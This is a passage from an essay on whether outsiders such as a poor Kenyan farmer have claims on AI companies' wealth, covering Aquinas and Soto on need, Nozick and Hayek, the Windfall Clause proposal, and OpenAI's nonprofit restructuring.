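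That tells the owner what he ought to do, but it doesn't yet give anyone a right to make him do it. Leo XIII made this distinction in *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. Once an owner has provided for his household and kept up his position in life, he has a duty to give to the poor out of what is left. But Leo XIII calls this a duty of charity, "save in extreme cases", and says that human law does not enforce it. He says that rulers owe the working classes distributive justice, and supports this with Aquinas's remark that what belongs to the whole in a sense belongs to the part. By this account, a poor man had a claim of justice on the state, but he had one on a rich stranger only if his need was extreme.

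Later teaching asked more of owners. In the Vatican's *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), Pius XI criticised the comfortable people of the previous century for wanting to leave the poor to charity alone, as though charity should "veil the violation of justice". The Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et spes* (1965) recognises everyone's right to a share of earthly goods sufficient for themselves and their families. It also says that people must help the poor, and not only out of their surplus. A note cites John XXIII's view that they should measure their surplus by the needs of others, which is a much stricter standard than measuring it by what they need to keep up their position in life. However, the document allows only the competent authority to transfer private goods to public ownership and requires fair compensation, so a government that wanted to take over an AI company would have to pay for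 it.

### When need creates a right

Aquinas thinks that whatever people have in superabundance is due, by natural law, to the support of the poor. But because many people are in need and the same goods can't help them all, he leaves each owner, as steward of his own goods, to decide whom to help. The ordinary duty to give is therefore an imperfect one, and being poor doesn't by itself entitle someone to demand a share.

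The exception is a need so "manifest and urgent" that it must be met with whatever is at hand. A person who is in danger and has no other remedy may take what he needs from another's property, openly or secretly. Aquinas denies that this is theft, since what the person takes to stay alive "becomes his own property by reason of that need". Someone else may also take it for him.

Suppose fifty hungry people live in a town and a baker has ten spare loaves. If all fifty can last until tomorrow and find food elsewhere, the baker ought to give the loaves away, but none of the fifty can insist on getting one. If one man collapses at the door and will die without bread, the baker must give him a loaf. The man has a right to it, even though the baker did not cause his hunger and never promised him anything. He would have the same right against any other owner with bread to spare.

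Much hardship falls between these two cases, and the Spanish Dominican Domingo de Soto dealt with it in a 1545 work on the poor. Blank explains that Soto distinguished extreme necessity, which threatens life, from serious necessity, which includes unemployment and the poverty that drives people into prostitution. For Soto, aid in extreme necessity is a duty of justice that a ruler may enforce with the threat of punishment, and foreigners can claim it too. In serious necessity, people have only a duty of hospitality, which no one can enforce.

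Soto still gave the second group the right to go and look for help. He argued that poverty is neither a crime nor a sin, so a city may not expel people for it. He also argued that a ruler who doesn't force the rich to feed the poor can't fairly stop the poor from leaving to find richer provinces or kinder people. He opposed investigating beggars for fraud unless there was already strong evidence against them, because everyone has a natural right to a good name. That argument would count against a welfare scheme that treated every applicant as a suspect.

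On Soto's view, the Kenyan farmer has a claim of justice, even against foreigners, if she is starving. If she is poor but not starving, she may cross a border and ask for help, but the people she asks are free to refuse.

### Which AI benefits could meet the test

A share of AI profits would rarely qualify. A starving person needs food, and anyone's money can buy it, so the right holds against whoever can help in time, who may be a local grain merchant rather than a chipmaker in California. AI wealth is as open to the claim as other wealth, but no more so. Losing a job to a language model doesn't qualify either, unless it puts the person's life in danger. Soto placed unemployment below that threshold. A chatbot subscription would also be hard to count as an essential need under the modern rule in the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, published by the American bishops' conference (USCCB),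 which gives food, shelter and clothing as examples.

A flood warning might qualify. Suppose a company's model forecasts that a river will flood a valley tonight, and the company is keeping the forecast for paying customers. The danger is urgent, the warning would let people escape, and they can't get it anywhere else. Sharing it would cost the company almost nothing. If Aquinas is right about bread, the people in the valley have a right to the forecast, and an employee who leaked it would be taking it for a neighbour in need.

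Medicine is a harder case and probably a more important one. Leo XIV recalls in paragraph 161 that most people could not easily benefit from medical advances during the recent pandemic. Suppose an AI company designs and patents the only drug that cures a fatal infection, and a factory in Nairobi could make it for a dollar a dose. Patients dying of the infection seem to meet every condition, and the factory would be acting on their behalf. The company would lose no doses, and it would lose few sales if the patients could never have paid its price. The case fits less well if the drug still needs two years of trials, because Aquinas had in mind a danger that the thing at hand can remove now.

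Aquinas's first reason for private property also counts against regular copying, since companies might put less effort into finding drugs that others could freely copy. That is a reason to deal with the problem by law rather than leave it to individual factories. Many countries already have such a law, which lets the government license a patented medicine without the owner's consent and pay the owner for it.

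Even where the right exists, it covers only a particular thing and lasts only as long as the danger does. A company could satisfy every such claim and remain about as rich as before.

### Wealth that nobody distributed

Nozick and the economist Friedrich Hayek would deny that outsiders have any wider claim. Like Nozick, Hayek thought that nobody hands out wealth in a market economy. The results are "neither intended nor foreseen", as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 84* quotes him, so people who do badly have nobody to blame. He thought only conduct can be just or unjust, and that the term "social justice", applied to a whole market society, was as nonsensical as "a moral stone", a phrase Tomasi quotes in *Free market fairness*. Hayek was objecting to claims like Leo's remark about systems that produce inequality almost automatically. Both men accept that inequality can arise without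 anyone intending it, but they disagree about whether it can then be an injustice.

In a passage reproduced in *Hayek on Social Justice*, Hayek concedes that if a power to distribute already exists, how it should share things out is a question of justice, and that even a presumption of equal shares would then appear justified. His prior question is whether people should have to submit to such a power at all, so his objection is to creating it. This matters for AI wealth because his argument does not excuse a state that already has a fund from dividing it fairly.

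In *Distributive Justice*, Nozick (1974) starts from how people got what they have. In his view, a person is entitled to something if she acquired it justly when nobody owned it, or if someone who was entitled to it justly transferred it to her. Whatever results from a just starting point by just steps is also just. He asks the reader to imagine any distribution she considers fair. A million people then buy tickets to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, and 25 cents from each ticket goes to him. He ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Everyone who paid was entitled to the money and chose to spend it that way. People who stayed at home have what they had before. Nozick asks how they could have acquired a claim to part of what others gave Chamberlain.

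The example applies easily to AI. If ten million people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot, the company takes in $2.4 billion a year, and people who didn't subscribe have lost nothing by the payments. Nozick's other well-known argument is harder to apply. He held that taxing earnings from labour is on a par with forced labour, because taking the earnings of five hours' work is like taking the five hours. But most of the new AI fortunes come from rising share prices, which don't correspond to any number of hours worked. He would still say that the owners are entitled to the shares.

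Finnis made his point about unowned natural resources against Nozick, who had written that things come into the world "already attached" to people with entitlements to them. In the Mises Institute article, David Gordon replies that Nozick was writing only about things that people have already justly acquired. This reply is stronger for AI than for land, because a language model was never an unowned resource. Engineers built it for a salary, on chips that the company had bought or rented. Leo's principle is therefore most vulnerable where he extends it to algorithms.

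Nozick's theory does not protect every AI fortune, though. It makes entitlement depend on how someone came to hold something, and it includes a principle for correcting past injustices, although Nozick admits that he knows of no thorough treatment of the subject. If a company built its model with material it took unjustly, its title to the profits is open to question. But the claim then belongs to the people it took the material from, not to everyone.

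### Property rules as a way of dividing

The natural-law reply is that goods can be "already attached" to people only under some rule that assigns them. Aquinas thought that people divided up the world's goods by agreement. According to Blank, the Jesuit Luis de Molina held that natural law requires people to find some division, to avoid the evils of common ownership, but doesn't specify which. Soto thought that natural law settles neither private nor common ownership and requires only that people's needs be met. On any of these views, a legislature that writes property law is dividing goods that were there for everyone, and it can set conditions on what each owner gets.

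Of the goods in paragraph 67, this reply is most convincing for patents. A company can stop others from copying a published invention only because the law forbids it, usually for about twenty years. A legislature that chose ten years would be giving the inventor less, rather than taking away something he had before there was a law. The reply is less convincing for a data centre, which would belong to the people who paid for it under almost any system of private property. It is least convincing for an algorithm that a company keeps secret, because the company is protected mainly by not telling anyone, although the law also helps to protect trade secrets.

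Hayek could accept that lawmakers are responsible for the rules and still insist on judging a rule without looking at who happens to get rich under it. That seems too strict. A legislature that keeps a patent rule, knowing what it does to dying patients, has made a choice, and by Hayek's own standard a choice can be unjust.

The reply is weaker against Nozick. Like the reply that Rawls's defenders make, it gives outsiders a complaint against the lawmakers but not against the owner. Nozick also believed that people have rights independent of legislation. Elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book from which *Distributive Justice* comes, he limits those rights: the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. But a researcher who creates a new cure may sell it on his own terms, because other people are no worse off than if he had never made it. Aquinas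 can agree with Nozick about the water hole but not about the cure, because for Aquinas it makes no difference whether the owner found the thing or made it. If a dying patient needs the cure and has no other remedy, it belongs to him.

### What remains without the theology

Leo's universal right depends on the premise that God gave the earth to the whole human family. If so, people who receive nothing from it are missing something that was theirs. Without that premise, the earth may have begun as everyone's property or as nobody's, and followers of Locke can say it was nobody's until someone put it to use.

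The rule about extreme need can survive this loss because none of Aquinas's three reasons for private property mentions God. They concern care, order and peace. An unbeliever can accept them and conclude that property has lost its point when respecting it means letting someone starve beside a full barn. *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* gives a fuller argument by defending how Aquinas reconciled two of his claims, that theft is always wrong and that a starving man may take bread. He denied that the taking is theft if the owner doesn't need the bread herself. Though this can look like a desperate way out, the paper argues that it is the only way to fit our ordinary beliefs about when people may keep things and when they may take them. It concludes that a plausible theory of property needs a basic sense of "belong" in which things belong to those who need them.

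Most people would think that the bread's owner wrongs the starving man if she bars her door to him. This suggests that he has a right to the bread. If taking it were theft that we should merely excuse, she would be allowed to bar the door, and he would have no complaint against her.

An unbeliever can therefore accept the claims to the flood warning and, less certainly, to the drug. She can also accept the point about patents, since it depends only on the fact that people make the law. But she can't use Leo's reason for thinking that a farmer who is poor but in no danger has a right in a company's algorithms. She would need a different argument, perhaps one about how much the farmer, or people like the farmer, contributed to making them.

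## The Windfall Clause, a company's promise to share extreme profits

An AI company could give the Kenyan farmer a claim to some of its wealth by promising to share it, with no need for a theory of where the wealth came from. Even Nozick, who denied that outsiders have a claim on what others justly hold, thought owners may give their holdings away or sign a contract to do so. Getting a company to promise is the hard part, since one that already makes trillions has little reason to. But a company that doubts it will ever make so much gives up very little by promising.

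*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) builds a proposal on that difference. Before anyone knows which of them will win, AI companies would sign a binding contract to give away part of any windfall, meaning profit so large that it is measured as a share of the world economy. The paper uses a rough threshold of 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its six authors all worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and OpenAI was one of several funders. The idea came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *windfall clause*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively.

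*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) places the clause between philanthropy and taxation. A company can choose whether to sign, but it has to pay once it has signed.

### The payment schedule

The contract needs a formula for the payment, and O'Keefe and colleagues offer one as an illustration. It works like an income tax, with a separate rate for each slice of a company's yearly pre-tax profit. The dollar figures in the middle column are based on current world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

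| Profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars, at $120 trillion | Rate on profit in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

If P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄ are the parts of the profit that fall in each bracket, from the lowest to the highest, the company owes:

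0 × P₁ + 0.01 × P₂ + 0.20 × P₃ + 0.50 × P₄

If every quarter matched its latest one, Nvidia would make about $261 billion in a year. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $141 billion, or $1.4 billion. That is less than a quarter of the dividend it will pay this December. The amount owed would probably be a little higher, since the $261 billion is profit after tax and the schedule counts profit before tax.

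Suppose a company made a profit of $3 trillion in a year, or 2.5% of world output. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $360 billion on the remaining $1.8 trillion. The total is $370.8 billion, about 12% of its profit. Shared equally among 8.3 billion people, that would be about $45 each.

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, whose profits had reached the 1% bracket, and they found none in history that had reached the 20% bracket. The 1% bracket raises little money. They included it mainly to get companies used to paying, but it also makes it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant the contract seriously.

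The schedule was designed with five other aims. Anyone should be able to check what a company owes. The thresholds should rise with the world economy, because a profit that looks like a windfall today might be ordinary in a much richer world. The payments should be large enough to help with the unemployment and inequality that a windfall might bring. A company should always keep more money by earning more, so the total it owes must not jump at any point. And a signatory shouldn't have to pay so much that it loses to rivals that never signed.

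O'Keefe and colleagues also consider basing the payment on a company's market value, which is harder to understate than profit because shareholders would object. This could require OpenAI and Anthropic to pay now, but it would also make them pay in years when they lose money.

### Why a company might sign, and whether it may

A company that signed could expect goodwill from its customers and might find it easier to hire researchers who care what their employer does. The political reason for signing seems stronger. If one company made trillions while many people lost their jobs, governments would face pressure to tax it heavily or seize it. Foreign governments would have less reason to seize its assets if their own citizens were due a share of the profits. The company would start to get these benefits when it signed, but would make the payments much later, if ever.

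To estimate the clause's cost, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion. The company would owe $488 billion a year, which they assume for simplicity would continue forever. They take 10% off for each year of delay and multiply by the 1% chance, which gives a present cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The more usual way to discount at 10%, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion, but either sum is small for a large technology company.

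The legal argument depends on the cost being small. Delaware, the most common state of incorporation for major American corporations, requires directors to act in the company's interests. Its courts rarely second-guess directors, but they expect donations to be reasonable, and they have used the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. The $3 trillion company would give more than that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the directors' decision by what it was expected to cost when they made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at about $100 million, and he later gained over $5.3 billion from them. Nobody would now call the grant unlawful just because it turned out to be worth so much. Shareholders who wanted to challenge a Windfall Clause would also have to sue within about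 three years of the signing.

This argument gets weaker as a windfall gets more likely. Suppose a company thinks it has a 20% chance of owing $371 billion a year, starting in ten years. At a 10% discount rate, and again assuming that the payments never stop, the expected cost is about $315 billion. Directors would struggle to show that goodwill was worth that much. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign. They also treat signing as evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon, which means that the companies easiest to sign up are the least likely to pay.

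Directors who sign are also giving away their shareholders' money. Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies, by giving them more power in practice than they have under ordinary corporate governance, and that this could make companies race harder. The proposal gives some basis for this worry, because O'Keefe and colleagues suggest persuading companies to sign by offering them some influence over how the money is spent. A chief executive with that influence would have a say over billions that would otherwise go to shareholders.

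### What a company owes before it signs

O'Keefe and colleagues call signing the clause "supererogatory", which means good but beyond what duty requires. If they are right, a company wrongs nobody by refusing to sign. But some of their own reasons for the clause suggest a duty. They point out that the public paid for much of the basic research behind AI and for the education of its engineers, and they think it appropriate for the public to recoup some of that investment. They also say that humanity as a whole will have borne the risk of these innovations. People who paid for something, or who ran a risk for someone else's profit, have grounds for complaint if they get nothing back.

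On Gutschke's reading of Aquinas, a company has a duty of general justice. Signing the clause would not fulfil that duty, because the money would go to people around the world and not to the treasury of the company's own country. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a private contract can't override a tax. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, suggests releasing a company from its payments if the clause and its taxes together became too heavy. The full report adds that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause, but a badly designed national tax should not. On Finnis's reading, the company already holds its surplus for the common benefit, and the clause puts part of that existing duty in writing.

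A duty of beneficence, the general duty to help others, would be looser than either. It is an imperfect duty, meaning that a company could meet it by signing the clause or in many other ways. Without a tax law, this seems to be the most that anyone can establish. Before a company signed, nobody could show that it owed 20% rather than 10%, or that it owed the money to the farmer rather than to a hospital in Ohio. The clause is attractive because people who think AI companies owe the world a great deal and people who think they owe it nothing can both accept that a company owes what it has signed for.

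O'Keefe and colleagues mention a case that shows how little an offer that binds nobody is worth to the people it is meant to help. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The Congolese people the money might have helped could do nothing about his decision.

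### Who can sue after signing

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company contract with the distributor, the body that receives the money. This puts the company in Carol's position, the distributor in Ben's and the farmer in Ann's, so the right to sue belongs to the distributor. If the distributor has promised something in return, such as publicising the company's generosity, the two have an ordinary contract. If it has promised nothing, O'Keefe and colleagues still expect American courts to enforce the agreement, because they have long favoured charities that sue over promised donations. Courts in New York and California also require somebody to have acted on the promise, for instance by setting up the distributor.

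A company that has signed its own clause can't sue a rival that doesn't pay unless the companies also made promises to one another. It may well feel cheated if it signed because it expected the others to pay, but the rival's contract with a distributor gives it no rights.

What the farmer can demand depends on the kind of distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three:

- A *Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund* would employ experts to make grants to the projects that do the most good for the money.
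- A *Windfall Trust* would hold the money for everyone alive, as equal beneficiaries.
- An *AI for Good Fund* would pay teams to apply AI to goals such as the United Nations' targets for ending poverty and hunger.

She would have the strongest position under the Windfall Trust, because trust law lets beneficiaries hold trustees to account. If the trustees received $370.8 billion and decided to pay it all out equally, she would be due about $45 and could demand any shortfall. She would not be entitled to a share of the Wellbeing Fund. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of a charity for misusing its money. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest giving an outside party a contractual right to monitor the fund and take it to court.

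They want any distributor to be effective, accountable, legitimate to the public and acceptable to the companies. Some of these aims conflict. They note that the charity evaluator GiveWell finds that several health programmes, including malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. A distributor free to follow that evidence might help the farmer's district far more than $45 a head would, but she would have no claim if it chose another district.

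### Why breaking the promise might pay

A right to sue is of little use if the court can't order an adequate remedy. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a law student argues that English courts often couldn't order one, and that courts in other common law countries may have the same difficulty.

The problem arises when a company breaks the contract before the windfall. If it refused to pay afterward, the distributor could show what it was owed. English courts award damages only for losses that both sides knew, when they signed, were "not unlikely" to follow from a breach, and they ignore any chance that amounts to "remote speculation". Until the windfall happened, a judge might find it outlandish that one company was about to earn more than 1% of world output.

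The law student gives an example in which company A has signed the clause and company B has not. One of A's large shareholders believes that one of its business units has an 80% chance of producing a windfall soon, but few other people know this. The shareholder gets A to sell the unit to B in exchange for shares in B, which A passes on to its own shareholders. When the windfall comes, B earns it, so A owes nothing on it, but A's shareholders still profit through their shares in B. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth, that A had broken its obligations at least negligently, and that B had acted in bad faith.

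O'Keefe and colleagues answered that the price of such a sale would count as part of A's profit, so the clause would apply to it, and A would have no reason to accept less than the unit was worth. This answer works if the price reflects the coming windfall. But if the market doesn't expect one, the recorded price might be only $100 billion, all of which would fall in the 0% bracket if A had no other profit that year.

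A court can order a company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance, instead of awarding damages. English courts won't order it if the other side gave nothing for the promise, if damages would be adequate, or if the order would make the company break a contract with an innocent third party. The law student therefore recommends that the distributor give something in return, and that the company promise a special class of shares instead of cash, because the courts regard some shares as irreplaceable.

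The post has two suggestions for raising the damages. A panel of experts could estimate how likely the windfall was, although the company would push for sceptics on the panel. Or the contract could state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic prospect, so that the company couldn't deny it in court. The law student thinks judges would probably strike out such a term as a penalty.

That statement would also cause trouble in Delaware. The directors' defence there is that a windfall was so unlikely when they signed that the promise cost almost nothing, but the distributor's claim for damages requires a windfall likely enough for a court to take seriously. A company could hardly tell its shareholders the first and write the second into the contract. Both positions could hold if the chance were, say, 5%, which might be low enough to make the promise cheap and high enough to count as more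 than speculation, but the range of chances that would satisfy both courts looks narrow.

Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different worry in 2020, about how much a company would spend to escape the clause. Cullen O'Keefe, who posts as Cullen, published the critique on the same forum (Cullen, 2022, *Jan Leike*). Leike imagines a company that makes $11 trillion in a year and could rationally spend up to $10 trillion of it on lawyers to get out. If drafting the clause had cost $10 million, the company could outspend the drafters by a million to one. Leike doubts that courts have ever dealt with a ratio much above a thousand to one. The ratio was lower than that even in the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners who mostly represented themselves.

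The $10 trillion figure is too high for the illustrative schedule, under which a company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion, still some 200,000 times the drafting budget. A commenter, Brad West, replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, and that beyond some point the outcome depends on the judge and the evidence. The intended recipients would also have reason to spend heavily, if they could raise the funds.

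Cullen agreed that the critique was not decisive. He thought the worst arrangement would be for a huge number of people to each have to sue for themselves. He would name one recipient or a few, so that somebody had enough at stake to sue, and would make the company pay the legal costs of anyone who enforced the contract. This is good advice, but it protects the farmer's money best by giving someone else the right to sue for it.

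### A model of when companies would join

Enforcement would matter less if companies wanted to keep the clause. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, argue that companies often would, because sharing the profits makes the race to build advanced AI less dangerous. Their paper extends a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

Each company in the model has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, is how much worse losing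 is than winning, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

If the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the safety level is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If e were 0.2, the same lead would allow full safety.

The clause works by reducing e. The winner gives some fraction of the prize to good causes, and every company, including the losers, gets some satisfaction from the gift. A prize given away entirely is worth 1 − d to each company, where d is the shortfall from the value of keeping it all. If the companies have pledged the whole prize, winning and losing are worth the same, so no company has a reason to cut corners on safety.

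In the paper's main example there are two companies, a maximum capability of 2 and an e of 0.5. Without a clause, the risk of disaster averages 23%, and each company's expected payoff is about 0.58. If both pledge the whole prize, there is no disaster and each gets 1 − d, so both gain by joining if d is below about 0.42. This limit rises as the race gets more dangerous, which happens when there are more competitors, when they are more evenly matched, or when they mind losing more. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company can stay out and let the others pay.

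The result depends heavily on d. A value of 0.42 means that a company values giving the prize to good causes 58% as much as keeping it. Few shareholders would value giving away a trillion dollars that highly. If a company puts no value on the donations, the clause shrinks the prize without making the race safer, and the company will never want to join.

Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, but their formulas don't support this in the main example. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2 are at least 0.5 apart 56% of the time. With a lead that large, the leader would be perfectly safe without any clause, so the clause would only cost it money. If d is 0.4 and the companies have pledged everything, the leader gets 0.6 with the clause and would do better without it whenever its lead exceeds 0.3, which happens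 72% of the time. The company that is behind would always want to keep the clause, but the leader has to pay. In a closer race, the leader would more often want to keep it too.

The model also assumes that the winner pays, which the law student doubts. Every competitor has to sign, so a single refusal would stop the clause from taking effect.

### Pledges, trusts and sharing earlier

No leading AI company seems to have signed a Windfall Clause. A non-profit called the Windfall Trust works on ways to share the gains from advanced AI, but it has no windfall to distribute until companies sign contracts with it.

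Rich individuals have promised more than companies have. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the Giving Pledge, a non-binding commitment by billionaires to give away more than half their wealth, and the Founders Pledge, which binds technology entrepreneurs to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their shares. The $114 billion or so that Anthropic's founders have pledged is no more binding than the Giving Pledge, but it would come from shares they already own. Under the clause, Nvidia would now pay $1.4 billion and Anthropic nothing. To give a charity a legal claim to the money, the founders could sign a contract like the one the Founders Pledge uses. The law student notes that the Founders Pledge contract isn't framed purely as a gift, perhaps so that a court will enforce it.

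Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, writing in Noema, want to spread opportunity early, while the AI economy is still taking shape, instead of redistributing money later. This would avoid much of the trouble over enforcement, because people who already have a skill, a stake in a business or the use of a good model don't have to win a lawsuit against one of the richest companies in history to get it. But nobody knows which skills will keep their value. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI may advance faster than people can retrain, and a translator who retrained for a job that AI then took over would still need the money. Somebody also has to pay for early sharing now, whereas a company could sign the clause in 2020 at almost no cost. And until a government or a company commits to providing training or cheap access to a model, the farmer can't demand either, just as she can't demand her $45.

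## OpenAI's foundation and the duty to benefit humanity

The Kenyan farmer is already a beneficiary of some AI wealth, whether or not any company ever signs a Windfall Clause. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on its tax filing. Its directors have a legal duty to use those assets for the mission, but the farmer can't take them to court if they don't.

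### A cap on investors' returns

In 2019 the non-profit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give. It kept control of the subsidiary and limited what investors could earn. OpenAI said its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that it expected lower limits for later ones. Any profit beyond these limits would go to the non-profit. This was in effect a Windfall Clause with a top rate of 100%, and it was already in force.

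Until those profits came, the non-profit had little to spend. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and it gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in the same article, warns against judging OpenAI by its finances alone, because it also matters whether its product serves humanity. That is reasonable, but it makes the duty harder to define, because a company that offers the public a free chatbot can argue that it benefits humanity even if it donates nothing.

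### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI at first planned to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the non-profit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 removed the cap and turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

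According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That would require growth of nearly 17% a year.

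The foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them. The company also needs the foundation's approval to change the mission or sell the business, under a memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

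When the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was also a director of the company. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. The California memorandum requires people who serve on both boards to take yearly training in their separate duties, but the company's own compliance officer helps give it.

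Both attorneys general also wanted the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who serves only on its board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. His appointment meets the Delaware condition. The California condition refers to a "current" director. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it, so whether his appointment is enough depends on how strictly one reads "current".

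### Whether 26% was a fair exchange

The non-profit gave up its right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns in exchange for about a quarter of the company. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accuses OpenAI's leaders of "stealing a charity", as Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports. Taylor (2025), the foundation's chair, defends the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone*, arguing that the foundation's stake will grow with the company and that the foundation now has access to large resources before AGI arrives.

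Let V be the value of everything the company will ever pay its owners, and let C be the total that investors and employees could have taken under the old cap. The non-profit would have received V − C under that cap, or nothing if V was smaller than C. It now receives 0.26 × V, which is more than it would have received before only if V is less than about 1.35 times C. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published C, so the table assumes that it was $1 trillion.

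| Value of the company (V) | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The critics must assume that the company could have grown far beyond the old limits with those limits still in place. Microsoft's investment of more than $13 billion before the restructuring, reported by The Decoder, is some evidence for this. But OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter alone was about as large, and investors might not have covered losses on that scale for a capped return.

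The defenders must assume either that the company will never be worth much more than the old limits, or that removing the cap will make it much more valuable. If it would have been worth $5 trillion under the cap, it must now be worth $15.4 trillion, about three times as much, for the foundation to do equally well. If it would have reached only $1 trillion, the foundation is better off with 26% of the company, whatever the company is now worth.

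Nobody knew in 2025 which of these outcomes would happen, so the fair comparison is between average values. Suppose that, whether or not the cap stayed, there was a 10% chance the company would be worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance it would be worth $1 trillion. The old right would then be worth $900 billion on average and the new stake $494 billion, even though the cap would have left the non-profit with nothing in 90% of cases. The warrant narrows this gap, but OpenAI's page doesn't give the number of extra shares. The tax filing values the foundation's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion.

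The defenders therefore have a good case if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary success, but the critics have a better one if it becomes the extraordinary success that the cap was written for, because the public gave up most in that case. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired an investment bank to check the terms, and fair financial treatment of the non-profit was one of her three aims, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view". Neither attorney general put a figure on the surrendered right in the published terms.

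### Who acts for humanity

If the price was too low, the non-profit is like an underpaid seller, and the shortfall is a matter of commutative justice, though someone still has to demand that it be paid.

A charity has no owners. Its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents, and if they sell or exchange an asset, they must use whatever they receive for the same purpose. The directors of OpenAI's foundation therefore have the same duty over its 26% stake as they had over the rights it replaced. In the California memorandum, OpenAI accepts that the foundation's directors owe duties to the non-profit, to its mission and to its "public beneficiaries".

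Members of the public generally can't sue over a breach of those duties. The usual justification is that a charity with eight billion beneficiaries would face endless lawsuits from people who had not lost any definite sum. The law instead makes the state's attorney general responsible for enforcing the duties. Jennings describes her office as the representative of a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has similar authority over charitable assets in his state, and can also let a private person sue in the state's name.

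If the foundation's directors paid $10 million to the chair's brother for work he never did, an attorney general could ask a court to order repayment to the foundation. The farmer and the laboratory that might otherwise have had a grant would receive nothing. If the attorney general decided not to act, the farmer could only ask them to reconsider.

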